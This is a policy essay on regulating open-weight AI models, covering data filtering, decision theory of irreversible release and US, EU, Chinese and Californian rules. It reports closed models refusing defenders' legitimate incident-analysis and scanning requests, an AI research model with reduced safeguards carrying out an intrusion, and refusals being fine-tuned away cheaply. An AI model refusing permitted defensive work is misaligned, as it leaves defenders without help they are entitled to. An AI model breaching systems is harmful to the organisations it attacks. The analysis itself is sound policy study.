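Removing dangerous knowledge before training is more promising than teaching a model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the dangerous ability, and a small change can expose it again. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find suitable data and train the model on it, which is why Tse and colleagues rate filtering the training data so highly. Filtering works best when the information is specialised and hard to find elsewhere, as some biological data is.

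Filtering is much harder to apply to hacking. The knowledge a model needs to repair software also helps it break software, so a developer can't remove the second ability without damaging the first. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately strengthened GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Published safeguards may therefore become fairly reliable for some biological risks well before they do for cyberattacks, and a policy on open weights could reasonably treat the two differently.

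### What defenders have gained so far

The best-known example of an open model helping defenders is still Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion. The attacking agent got access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI later investigated and found that one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

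Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct an attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable refused a large part of this work, according to Fortune (2026). The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, which the safeguards treated as an attempt to attack someone. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

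*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes another team that had the same problem as Hugging Face. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests, including one to scan software called OpenWorker. Such refusals burden defenders in a way that statistics about blocked attacks don't measure. Nobody has published figures on how often these refusals happen or how long it takes to get an exception.

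The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need models they can run themselves, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable weights. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models and still did the job, so a rule that delayed only the strongest releases might have made no difference. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a tested, self-hosted model ready for work that those safeguards block. The case also doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 helped, because nobody compared the results with what skilled analysts would have done without it.

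Defenders also have more to do than attackers, who need only one working exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and get people to install it. Finding those 10,000 vulnerabilities doesn't protect the public until somebody fixes them. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly fixes follow. If there are too few people to write and install patches, publishing another model will give defenders more flaws to fix and attackers more to exploit.

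Commey suggests two ways to help defenders in an emergency without publishing weights. A provider could approve identified responders in advance and relax its safeguards for them, with detailed logs and a later review. Or an organisation that runs critical infrastructure could keep a vetted private model on its own machines. Either would probably have met Hugging Face's needs. But the volunteers who maintain small, widely used software packages are unlikely to be on any provider's list, and they are the defenders who gain most from weights that anyone can download.

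## How irreversible release changes a choice under uncertainty

Governments have to choose a policy before they know whether publishing the strongest models does more good than harm. Whether this ignorance is a reason for neutrality depends on how bad the worst outcome of neutrality would be and what a government could learn by waiting.

### Three policies and two possible worlds

In a hypothetical example, openness in the most capable models is either good or bad for society on balance, and a government must choose a policy without knowing which. If it promotes openness, nearly every developer publishes its weights. If it is neutral in the hands-off sense, some do. If it restricts openness, nobody does, a result assigned a value of zero whether openness is good or bad.

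| Policy | Payoff if openness is good | Payoff if openness is bad | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promote | 10 | −20 | 20 |
| Stay neutral | 7 | −8 | 8 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Regret is the gap between what a policy yields and what the best policy would have yielded in the same circumstances. If openness is good, restriction yields 0 and promotion yields 10, so restriction's regret is 10.

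In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe near-consensus that a decision maker should first discard any option that is never better than some other option and is worse in at least one case. This step removes nothing here, because each policy beats each of the others in one of the two cases. Dominitz and Manski think there is no single best rule for choosing among the remaining options, only reasonable ones.

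One reasonable rule is to maximise the expected payoff. If p is the probability that openness is good, the expected payoffs are

- promote: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- stay neutral: 7p − 8(1 − p) = 15p − 8
- restrict: 0.

Neutrality comes out best if p is between 0.53 and 0.80. Below that range restriction is best, and above it promotion is.

This rule requires a value for p, and Dominitz and Manski, writing mainly about missing data, warn that people often have little credible basis for choosing one. The minimax-regret rule doesn't require p. It picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is neutrality, with a largest regret of 8. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst outcome. Maximin would choose restriction, because its worst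 outcome is 0, while those of the other policies are −8 and −20.

So ignorance supports neutrality under one of these rules but not all. A government that treated its ignorance as a 50% chance either way would expect −0.5 from neutrality and −5 from promotion, so it would restrict.

### When neutrality stops being a hedge

The figure of −8 assumes that neutrality does much less harm than promotion because fewer developers publish their models. That may be true of ordinary fraud, where each additional model makes things a little worse, but probably not of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because only one developer has to publish such a model for it to spread. Suppose, then, that neutrality's bad outcome is −15 and everything else is unchanged.

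Neutrality now has an expected payoff of 22p − 15 and is never the best policy, whatever the value of p. Restriction is best if p is below 0.67, and promotion is best above that. Restriction also has the smallest maximum regret, at 10, compared with 15 for neutrality and 20 for promotion.

A government that chose by weighted coin, promoting openness with a probability of 70% and otherwise restricting it, would on average get 7 if openness is good and −14 if it is bad. Neutrality also yields 7 in the good case, so it has a higher expected value than the coin only if it yields more than −14 in the bad case. To have the smallest maximum regret of the three policies, it has to lose less than 10 in the bad case. Neutrality is therefore a good hedge only if its results lie well between the extremes, and a policy that is halfway between two others on paper may not have such results.

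The regret rule has its own weakness, because its result depends on which possibilities are listed. Suppose someone adds a third case to the second version of the example, in which restriction lets a few companies take lasting control of AI. In that case, restriction scores −15, neutrality 5 and promotion 10. Restriction's maximum regret rises to 25, so neutrality again has the smallest maximum regret, at 15. The new case has this effect however unlikely it is, because the rule ignores probabilities.

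*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) raises a similar problem in climate policy. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio had used minimax regret to compare climate policies, assuming that one of six prominent climate models was correct. The later paper objects that there is no reason to assume this, since researchers have proposed many other models and perhaps none is fully accurate. The two cases in the release example are much cruder than a climate model. They leave out the possibility that openness is good for research but bad for hacking, or good this year but bad in five years.

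### What a delay can buy

A government may be able to delay its decision. Suppose publishing a model's weights now would bring society either a gain of 10 or a loss of 20. If the developer waits one period, researchers will find out which. If it is a gain, the developer publishes and society gets 80% of it. If it is a loss, the weights stay private.

Publishing now has an expected payoff of 30p − 20, and waiting has one of 8p. Publishing now is better only if

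30p − 20 > 8p,

or p above 0.91. If waiting were impossible, the bar would be 0.67. A government that is 80% sure that publication is good should therefore still wait, because publishing now has an expected payoff of 4 and waiting has one of 6.4.

Publishing early requires such a high probability of good news because it gains only 2 over waiting if the news is good, rather than the full 10, and loses 20 if the news is bad. Publishing now makes sense only if 2p is greater than 20(1 − p), which is the same condition as before.

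The bar is higher only because release is permanent. Suppose the developer could recall the weights after one period, and that only a fifth of the harm, 4 units, would have happened by then. Publishing now would have an expected payoff of 10p − 4(1 − p), and the bar would fall back to 0.67. A hosted model comes close to this, though switching it off cannot undo what users have already done with it.

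### Where the idea comes from

Economists developed the theory of irreversible choices under uncertainty for decisions about dams and wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural resource when development is permanent and its later consequences are uncertain. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the model with two periods. Development brings a known benefit in the first period and either a gain or a loss in the second, and the decision maker learns which before the second period begins. Developing immediately is right only if the first-period benefit exceeds the expected second-period loss. The size of the possible second-period gain doesn't affect this decision, because someone who waits can still develop in the second period if it would bring a gain.

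In 1974, Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion without tying it to a particular resource. Economists now call it the irreversibility effect: someone who expects to learn more should commit to less today. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested whether people behave this way by giving them a series of portfolio and investment choices, and the data strongly supported Henry's prediction. The experiment is evidence about how people choose, but the case for waiting rests on the arithmetic.

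Quasi-option value is Arrow and Fisher's term for the value of being able to use later information. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as its conditions. In the release example with p at 0.8, a government that expected to learn nothing by waiting would value the wait at 80% of 4, or 3.2. If it expected to learn the truth, it would value the wait at 6.4. The quasi-option value is the difference, which is also 3.2.

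Quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. If p is 0.95, this value is 0.8, but publishing now has an average payoff of 8.5, compared with 7.6 for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann say the economist Freeman confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be right. Permanence reduces the action's benefits, and the decision maker weighs those reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

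Fisher and Hanemann add that quasi-option value isn't a separate benefit to add to the analysis. The comparison of 30p − 20 with 8p already includes it, so a government that added something extra for irreversibility would count that value twice.

Economists disagree about how widely the irreversibility effect holds. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that the original results cover all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. Later economists argued that the effect often fails when people can choose any amount of investment and benefits are nonlinear. Narain and colleagues reply that the real exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. The dispute matters little for a single set of model weights, because a developer either publishes them or doesn't.

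In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) turned the same reasoning into a rule for regulators. If they don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, he argued, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For open weights, that option is a delay, which in the example means giving up a fifth of the gain.

### If someone else may publish first

A delay protects people only if the capability stays out of reach in the meantime. Suppose that during the wait a foreign developer may publish an equivalent model, with the same payoffs of 10 or −20, also reduced to 80% because they arrive later. If the probability of this is f, publishing now is better if

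p > (20 − 16f)/(22 − 16f).

The bar is 0.91 if there is no chance of a foreign release, 0.86 if the chance is even, and 0.67 if a foreign release is certain, which is the same as if nobody could wait. The bar falls slowly at first as the chance rises, so waiting can still make sense even when the risk of a foreign release is serious. Since the best open models trail closed ones by about three to seven months, f, the chance of a foreign release during the delay, is probably low for a delay of a few weeks and high for a delay of a year.

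Waiting can still help even if a foreign release is certain, as long as defenders use the time to prepare. Suppose they halve the possible harm, from 20 to 10. Waiting then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × (20p − 10), and publishing now is again the better choice only if p is above 0.86. This argument works only if defenders actually reduce the harm, for example by installing patches or screening DNA orders.

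### Gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the logic of waiting to a technology, such as generative AI, that can spread through an economy one sector at a time. The technology makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it becomes worthwhile to adopt the technology in more sectors.

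In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20% chance to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. Adoption is therefore slow. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, no sector should adopt the new one for roughly the first 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

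If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years, even though faster growth makes the technology more valuable. Adoption slows partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay now hardly affects them. But if the damage is smaller than what a sector produces with the technology, faster growth speeds up adoption.

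The decades in this example shouldn't guide AI policy, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the input values are hugely uncertain. Their more useful result is that even a decision maker who doesn't mind risk for its own sake should be cautious, because some damage is permanent. They also find that companies left alone adopt the technology too quickly, since each bears only part of the damage it causes.

It is less clear how to apply gradual adoption to open weights, which Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't distinguish from hosted access. A developer can't restrict published weights to a tenth of the economy, but it can offer a hosted version first, or publish its weaker models and hold back the strongest. The second option resembles their "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors where the potential damage is low may adopt the technology freely and the others must wait until it seems reasonably safe.

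### What people can learn only after release

All of this assumes that information arrives while people wait. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they concede that early adoption might help people learn.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In its two-period model, harm shows up only if people use the technology, and they are more likely to notice it the more they use it. The table compares early adoption when learning about harm requires use, and when tests and time are enough, with a baseline where nobody learns anything. An optimist here is someone who expects, on current evidence, that the benefits will exceed the harm.

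| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| From tests and time alone | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Suppose adoption has a net benefit of 10 or −20 in each of two periods, the second period counts for 80% as much as the first, and adoption is permanent. Under Gans's assumptions, full adoption in the first period is best if p, the probability that the benefit is 10, is above 0.78, whether people learn from tests or from use. This threshold is lower than 0.91 because waiting here gives up more than half of the total gain. Below 0.78, the best choice depends on how people learn. If tests would settle the question, it is best to adopt nothing and wait. If only use reveals harm, it is best to adopt partially, at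 about 60% if p is 0.70 and about 45% if p is 0.65. At 0.65, the decision maker accepts a small expected loss in the first period to find out more.

Published weights don't allow such a compromise, because nobody can publish a fraction of a model. If only publication can reveal the harm, waiting provides no information and the bar in the release example returns to 0.67. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows more generally that the irreversibility effect can disappear when an irreversible commitment is the only source of information. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms, which are also hard to recall.

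Fisher and Hanemann would question how often an irreversible step is needed to learn more. An oil company may have to drill off the Californian coast to learn whether there is oil, but even then it needs only a few exploratory wells. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. For AI, hosted access and tests on privately held weights can similarly provide information before anyone releases the weights.

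Only publication can still reveal some things, such as what thousands of strangers will build with a model and how many criminals will run it. Gans thinks laboratory tests are weakest where harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. But publication is a poor way to gather this information, because downloaded copies leave no usage records. Learning from use is therefore a better argument for broad hosted access than for open weights.

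The value of waiting also depends on how good the tests are. If the tests have an even chance of being inconclusive, the bar in the release example falls from 0.91 to 0.86. A government that delays publication but doesn't fund the tests loses part of the gain and learns very little.

### Restrictions that are hard to undo

Supporters of open release can argue that restricting it could also have permanent effects. If the few dominant firms that AI Frontiers warns about became entrenched during a restriction, lifting it later wouldn't bring back the open developers that had shut down or the programmers who had built their work around hosted models.

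Gans gives a similar example from nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs and the civilian industry kept using them, although other designs might have been safer or more efficient. Gans uses this example to argue for funding several kinds of AI system at once, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant kind proves harmful. Keeping open developers in business during a restriction would serve a similar purpose.

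Delay can also mean missing an opportunity altogether. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises asking how far a later action could still achieve similar benefits with similarly low harms. In the release example, 80% of the gain survives the wait. If only half survived, the bar for publishing now would be 0.80, and if none did, 0.67. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also allows for lasting losses under controlled access, from political capture or a failure that hits many services at once, although its baseline sets them to zero.

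Copies of published weights survive whatever a government does, but whether a restriction does lasting damage depends on how long it stays in place and how markets respond. A three-month delay for one model is unlikely to destroy an open ecosystem that already has many capable models, though a ten-year licensing system might. The option-value argument therefore supports short delays, with tests under way and a fixed end date, much more strongly than it supports an indefinite restriction. A fixed end date also puts the burden on regulators to show what they have learned before they extend the delay.

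## Whether one rule can treat open and closed models alike

None of the main rules and proposals is neutral between open and closed models in all four senses. The American order of June 2026 comes closest, but the government reportedly applies it in a way that favours American open models.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Tilt of the text | Tilt in practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
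| California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in 2024 | None | Against open release on later misuse, in favour of it on shutdown |
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | In force | For open | Slightly for open |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | None | Probably against open |
| US export rule on weights, January 2025 | Abandoned in May 2025 | For open | For open |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Policy, not law | For open | Slightly for open |
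| US order of 2 June 2026 | In force, with a voluntary review framework | None in the order | For American open models, if reports about the framework are right |
| US measures against Moonshot AI | Threatened in July 2026 | None | Against Chinese open models |
| China's AI export controls | Draft, with a registration duty in force | Lightest on hosted services | Lightest on hosted services, but so far light on open release too |

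### California's shutdown duty

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to test these models, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

Open-source developers feared that early drafts of California's SB 1047 required them to shut down copies of their models that other people had downloaded. No developer can do that, so the requirement would have effectively banned publishing weights. Amendments limited it to copies under the developer's control. By August 2024, when the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source work, the requirement favoured open developers. A company that hosted its model would have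 needed a way to stop every copy its customers used, while one that had published its weights would have needed to stop only the copies it controlled.

The duty to prevent later misuse had the opposite effect. It extended to copies that someone else had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning was very large and cost more than $10 million. Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, so the original developer's duty would still have covered a copy altered in this way. The developer wouldn't automatically have been liable, since the standard was reasonable care, but a court might well have decided that publishing a dangerous model whose safeguards anyone could remove so cheaply didn't meet that standard.

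SB 1047 was therefore formally neutral but not hands-off, because it prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It was only roughly risk-based, since it relied on computing power and cost instead of capability. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* lists it among proposals to limit the distribution of open models, which fits the bill's likely effect better than its wording, since it never singled out open models.

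Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting instead that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it gives the state no power to stop a release.

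### The EU's exemption and where it ends

The EU AI Act sets lighter rules for open models than for closed ones. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. The Act exempts developers from both duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

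Part of this exemption only removes duplication, because a company that builds on an open model can already look up much of what it needs. The rest gives open developers an advantage, since regulators may want to know things about the training process that the developer hasn't published. The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. Under its 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if large users need a separate commercial agreement, so Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify.

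Open developers lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, open and closed developers both have to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The wording is the same for everyone, but the duties affect the two forms differently:

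- A company that hosts its model can look for incidents in its own logs. An open developer has to rely on what other people report.
- Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers guard the weights only until they publish them. A closed developer has to keep paying for that security.
- The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An open developer can take down its own files but can't recall other people's copies.
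- Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original computing power. Removing safeguards takes far less.

The cybersecurity duty costs closed developers more, but the recall power probably matters most, because an open developer can't fully comply with it however much it spends. So although the risk-based threshold treats open and closed models alike, the duties that apply above it probably make open release less attractive.

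Özcan and colleagues worry that open models in the EU may get less scrutiny than equally capable closed ones. Above the threshold, nothing in the law justifies less scrutiny, but enforcement might still lead to it, because the Commission has much less leverage over a Chinese laboratory with no European business than over a company that sells subscriptions in Europe.

The 2026 amendments did little to change this balance. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added a ban on "nudification" apps that applies from 2 December 2026. The delay concerns uses of AI such as hiring, and the ban targets one harmful use, regardless of whether the developer publishes the model's weights.

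### American support and American review

The US government has often treated open models more leniently than closed ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A developer that needed a licence to share its weights with a foreign partner could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

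The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 takes a hands-off form of neutrality, leaving developers to choose between open and closed release. But it also calls for a supportive environment for open models, because the administration hoped American ones would become standards in business and research worldwide. It recommends better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, which can also help closed developers. It also recommends encouraging small businesses to adopt open models, which explicitly favours open release. This preference is mild because the plan creates no legal duties.

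President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is worded more neutrally. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules allow for up to 30 days of government access. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* says the order creates no power to require licences or advance approval.

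On paper, the order is hands-off, neutral and risk-based, but the framework seems less neutral. The version the agencies completed in August reportedly leaves out American open-weight models. This is hard to confirm because the government hadn't published the framework by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders couldn't be sure which models the framework covers, and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

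If the reports are right, the government reviews closed models but excludes open ones, whose release it can't reverse. Thirty days of testing are more useful before a developer publishes weights, because a closed developer can still act on problems found after release. A reasonable defence of the exclusion is that the best American open model trails the best closed ones by about six months, so the government has probably already tested something equally capable. But a capability threshold that accounts for existing models would let those open models through anyway. Excluding open models by name matters only if an American company publishes one at the frontier, which is when review would be most useful.

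The strictest American measure so far also applied to closed models. On 12 June 2026, ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department issued a directive that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. The directive was a licence requirement, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The department could shut the models down only because one company controlled access to them. American export rules generally don't cover software and technology that are already public, so a similar directive would have had little legal or practical effect on downloaded weights.

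### The response to Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (CNAS, 2026) reports that within a day it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for coding web interfaces. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable through a covert platform and of obtaining restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026).

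Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration supports open-source models but not the theft of intellectual property, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes his warning that sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation.

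China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the ministry was denying only improper distillation. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources contributed a great deal to K3's success. That may be true even if Moonshot also distilled Fable.

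None of these threats became a rule at the time. In *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, Schwartz reported a formal investigation into how Chinese firms got their chips. But an official described talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List as preliminary, and no listing has been reported since.

A penalty for distillation is neutral in wording, because a closed developer can distil a rival's model too. But it mainly protects closed developers, since distilling a hosted model against its owner's wishes takes something the owner was selling, whereas developers of permissively licensed models have already given theirs away. In Moonshot's case, the penalty would also fall on an open competitor. People who believe the allegation can reasonably see this as ordinary enforcement, while those who doubt it can see a trade barrier. Settling that disagreement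 would take evidence about how Moonshot trained K3 rather than a definition of neutrality.

The Entity List is also poorly designed for keeping a published model out of the country. It normally restricts what people may send to a listed company, and an American who downloads K3 from a public site sends Moonshot almost nothing. A listing might still lead cautious American companies to stop using the model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls putting export controls on imports "puzzling". The article lists other measures that officials floated, including a ban on Chinese models in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and emergency economic powers.

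A listing would hurt Moonshot's business, but people who already had K3's weights could keep running them. Moonshot would find it harder to buy American technology, and American cloud companies might be unable to sign the agreement that K3's licence requires of large hosts.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government is also trying to control powerful models without giving up the advantages of open release. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November.

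The technologies that China would ban from export include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, according to 谢 and 黄's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, gives some of the numerical limits in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, including training with more than 10²⁶ operations, having more than 2 trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. China would also ban the export of any model trained on data that the state classes as "core", whatever the model's size.

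For a restricted model, the rules depend on how it reaches people abroad.

| Route | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- |
| API, website, app or lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Deployment on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
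| Other local deployment abroad | Ordinary export licence |

The heaviest burden therefore falls on releases between fully closed and fully open. A Chinese company that wants to install its model privately for a foreign bank would need permission, while one that published the same weights for everyone would get nearly instant approval. This makes sense if Beijing wants the influence that comes from open release and mainly wants to monitor private transfers. It makes less sense as protection against misuse, because the bank is an identifiable customer, unlike the people who download a public model.

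The draft isn't formally neutral, but the difference in burden between hosting and publishing a model is small for now. An open release needs a licence that a hosted service doesn't, though officials currently promise to grant it automatically. The difference could grow, because officials could stop granting the licence automatically without rewriting the whole system. The automatic licence also doesn't appear to help a model that falls under an outright ban.

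In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, a Washington think tank, described the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long embrace of open models. His view has some support, because the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public release. But Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered under the new system and gone ahead with open releases. So far the draft looks more like a way to restrict open releases later than a decision to restrict them now.

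Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains why Beijing may hesitate to restrict open models. They bring Chinese companies attention, talent and possible cloud customers, and they challenge the high prices of American rivals. Chinese developers also lack the chips to serve many users while training new models, so they benefit when people run the models elsewhere. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, since the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach a large audience. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible trigger.

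Only part of the scheme is in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad, stating the recipient, country, intended use and expected value. On 2 November, *China Technology Export Controls* (China Briefing, 2026) still described the controls themselves as proposed. The comment period has since closed, but no final list has been reported.

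The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the revision doesn't target any particular country. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this with American controls, which vary by destination. The comparison is about neutrality between countries, and a rule can have that without being neutral between open and closed release, or the reverse.

### What a government can still do about a published file

Once weights are public, a government can punish people for using them, but it can't be sure of removing them. A national ban doesn't remove copies abroad, and anyone who can reach a foreign server can download one. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

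Whether one rule can treat open and closed models alike probably depends on the size of the model. Few people own enough hardware to run Kimi K3, so most would have to rent it, and a government can regulate the cloud companies that rent it out. It has no such control over a model that fits on a laptop. Hosting sites, banks and large employers would also obey a ban, but Amodei points out that legitimate businesses aren't the ones to worry about.

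Khawam thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is the moment before publication, when one company still holds the weights. An importing government doesn't control that moment for models from abroad. It can only influence what happens earlier, for example by restricting chips, or later, by regulating hosts and commercial users.

American law sets further limits. If the president declares a national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows broad restrictions on trade with foreign companies. But Congress exempted "information or informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, whatever their format. Courts relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

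It is unclear whether model weights would qualify. They are a finished file that people copy, like a recording, but their value lies in what they do, as with a machine. If they qualify, the exemption would protect free downloads much better than hosted access, because answering requests is a continuing service. Sanctions might then stop Americans from paying for Moonshot's API while leaving them free to download its model.

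Congress could get around the exemption by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025 despite a free-speech challenge. A law against publishing model weights would raise a different constitutional question, because it would stop people in the United States from sharing a file, regardless of who owned the company that made it.

Chilson and Whitehair argue that weights are speech, citing the encryption cases of the 1990s. Some appeals courts treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights fit this reasoning poorly, since nobody writes them line by line or reads them to learn what the developer thinks. In 2001, an appeals court decided that code can be speech and still be regulated for what it does, and it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. That case is probably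 the closer precedent, because the concern with a dangerous model is also what it does.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965, requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the restriction is justified. A short review with a fixed deadline could meet these conditions more easily than an open-ended licence. Anthropic has similarly suggested that an agency might have to go to court before stopping a model, though a government might struggle to prove a danger that its tests can only partly measure.

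### Duties that only a host can carry out

Like the monitoring rule discussed earlier, duties to recall a dangerous version or to answer for what later users do assume that a developer still controls its model. This assumption is the main obstacle to a single rule, and lawmakers usually respond with exemptions for open developers.

Some exemptions for open models are much easier to justify than others. Society loses almost nothing by dropping the duties to guard weights that anyone can download and to send customers documents that are already public. Exempting open models from monitoring or recall gives up some protection, and lawmakers should admit that they are accepting more risk in exchange for the benefits of openness.

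SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model under their control. This compromise made the duty possible to perform, but it left the bill with no way to stop the copies that would have been hardest to control. For those, the bill relied on developers taking reasonable care before release, which is a sensible place to put the duty but may require more of an open developer.

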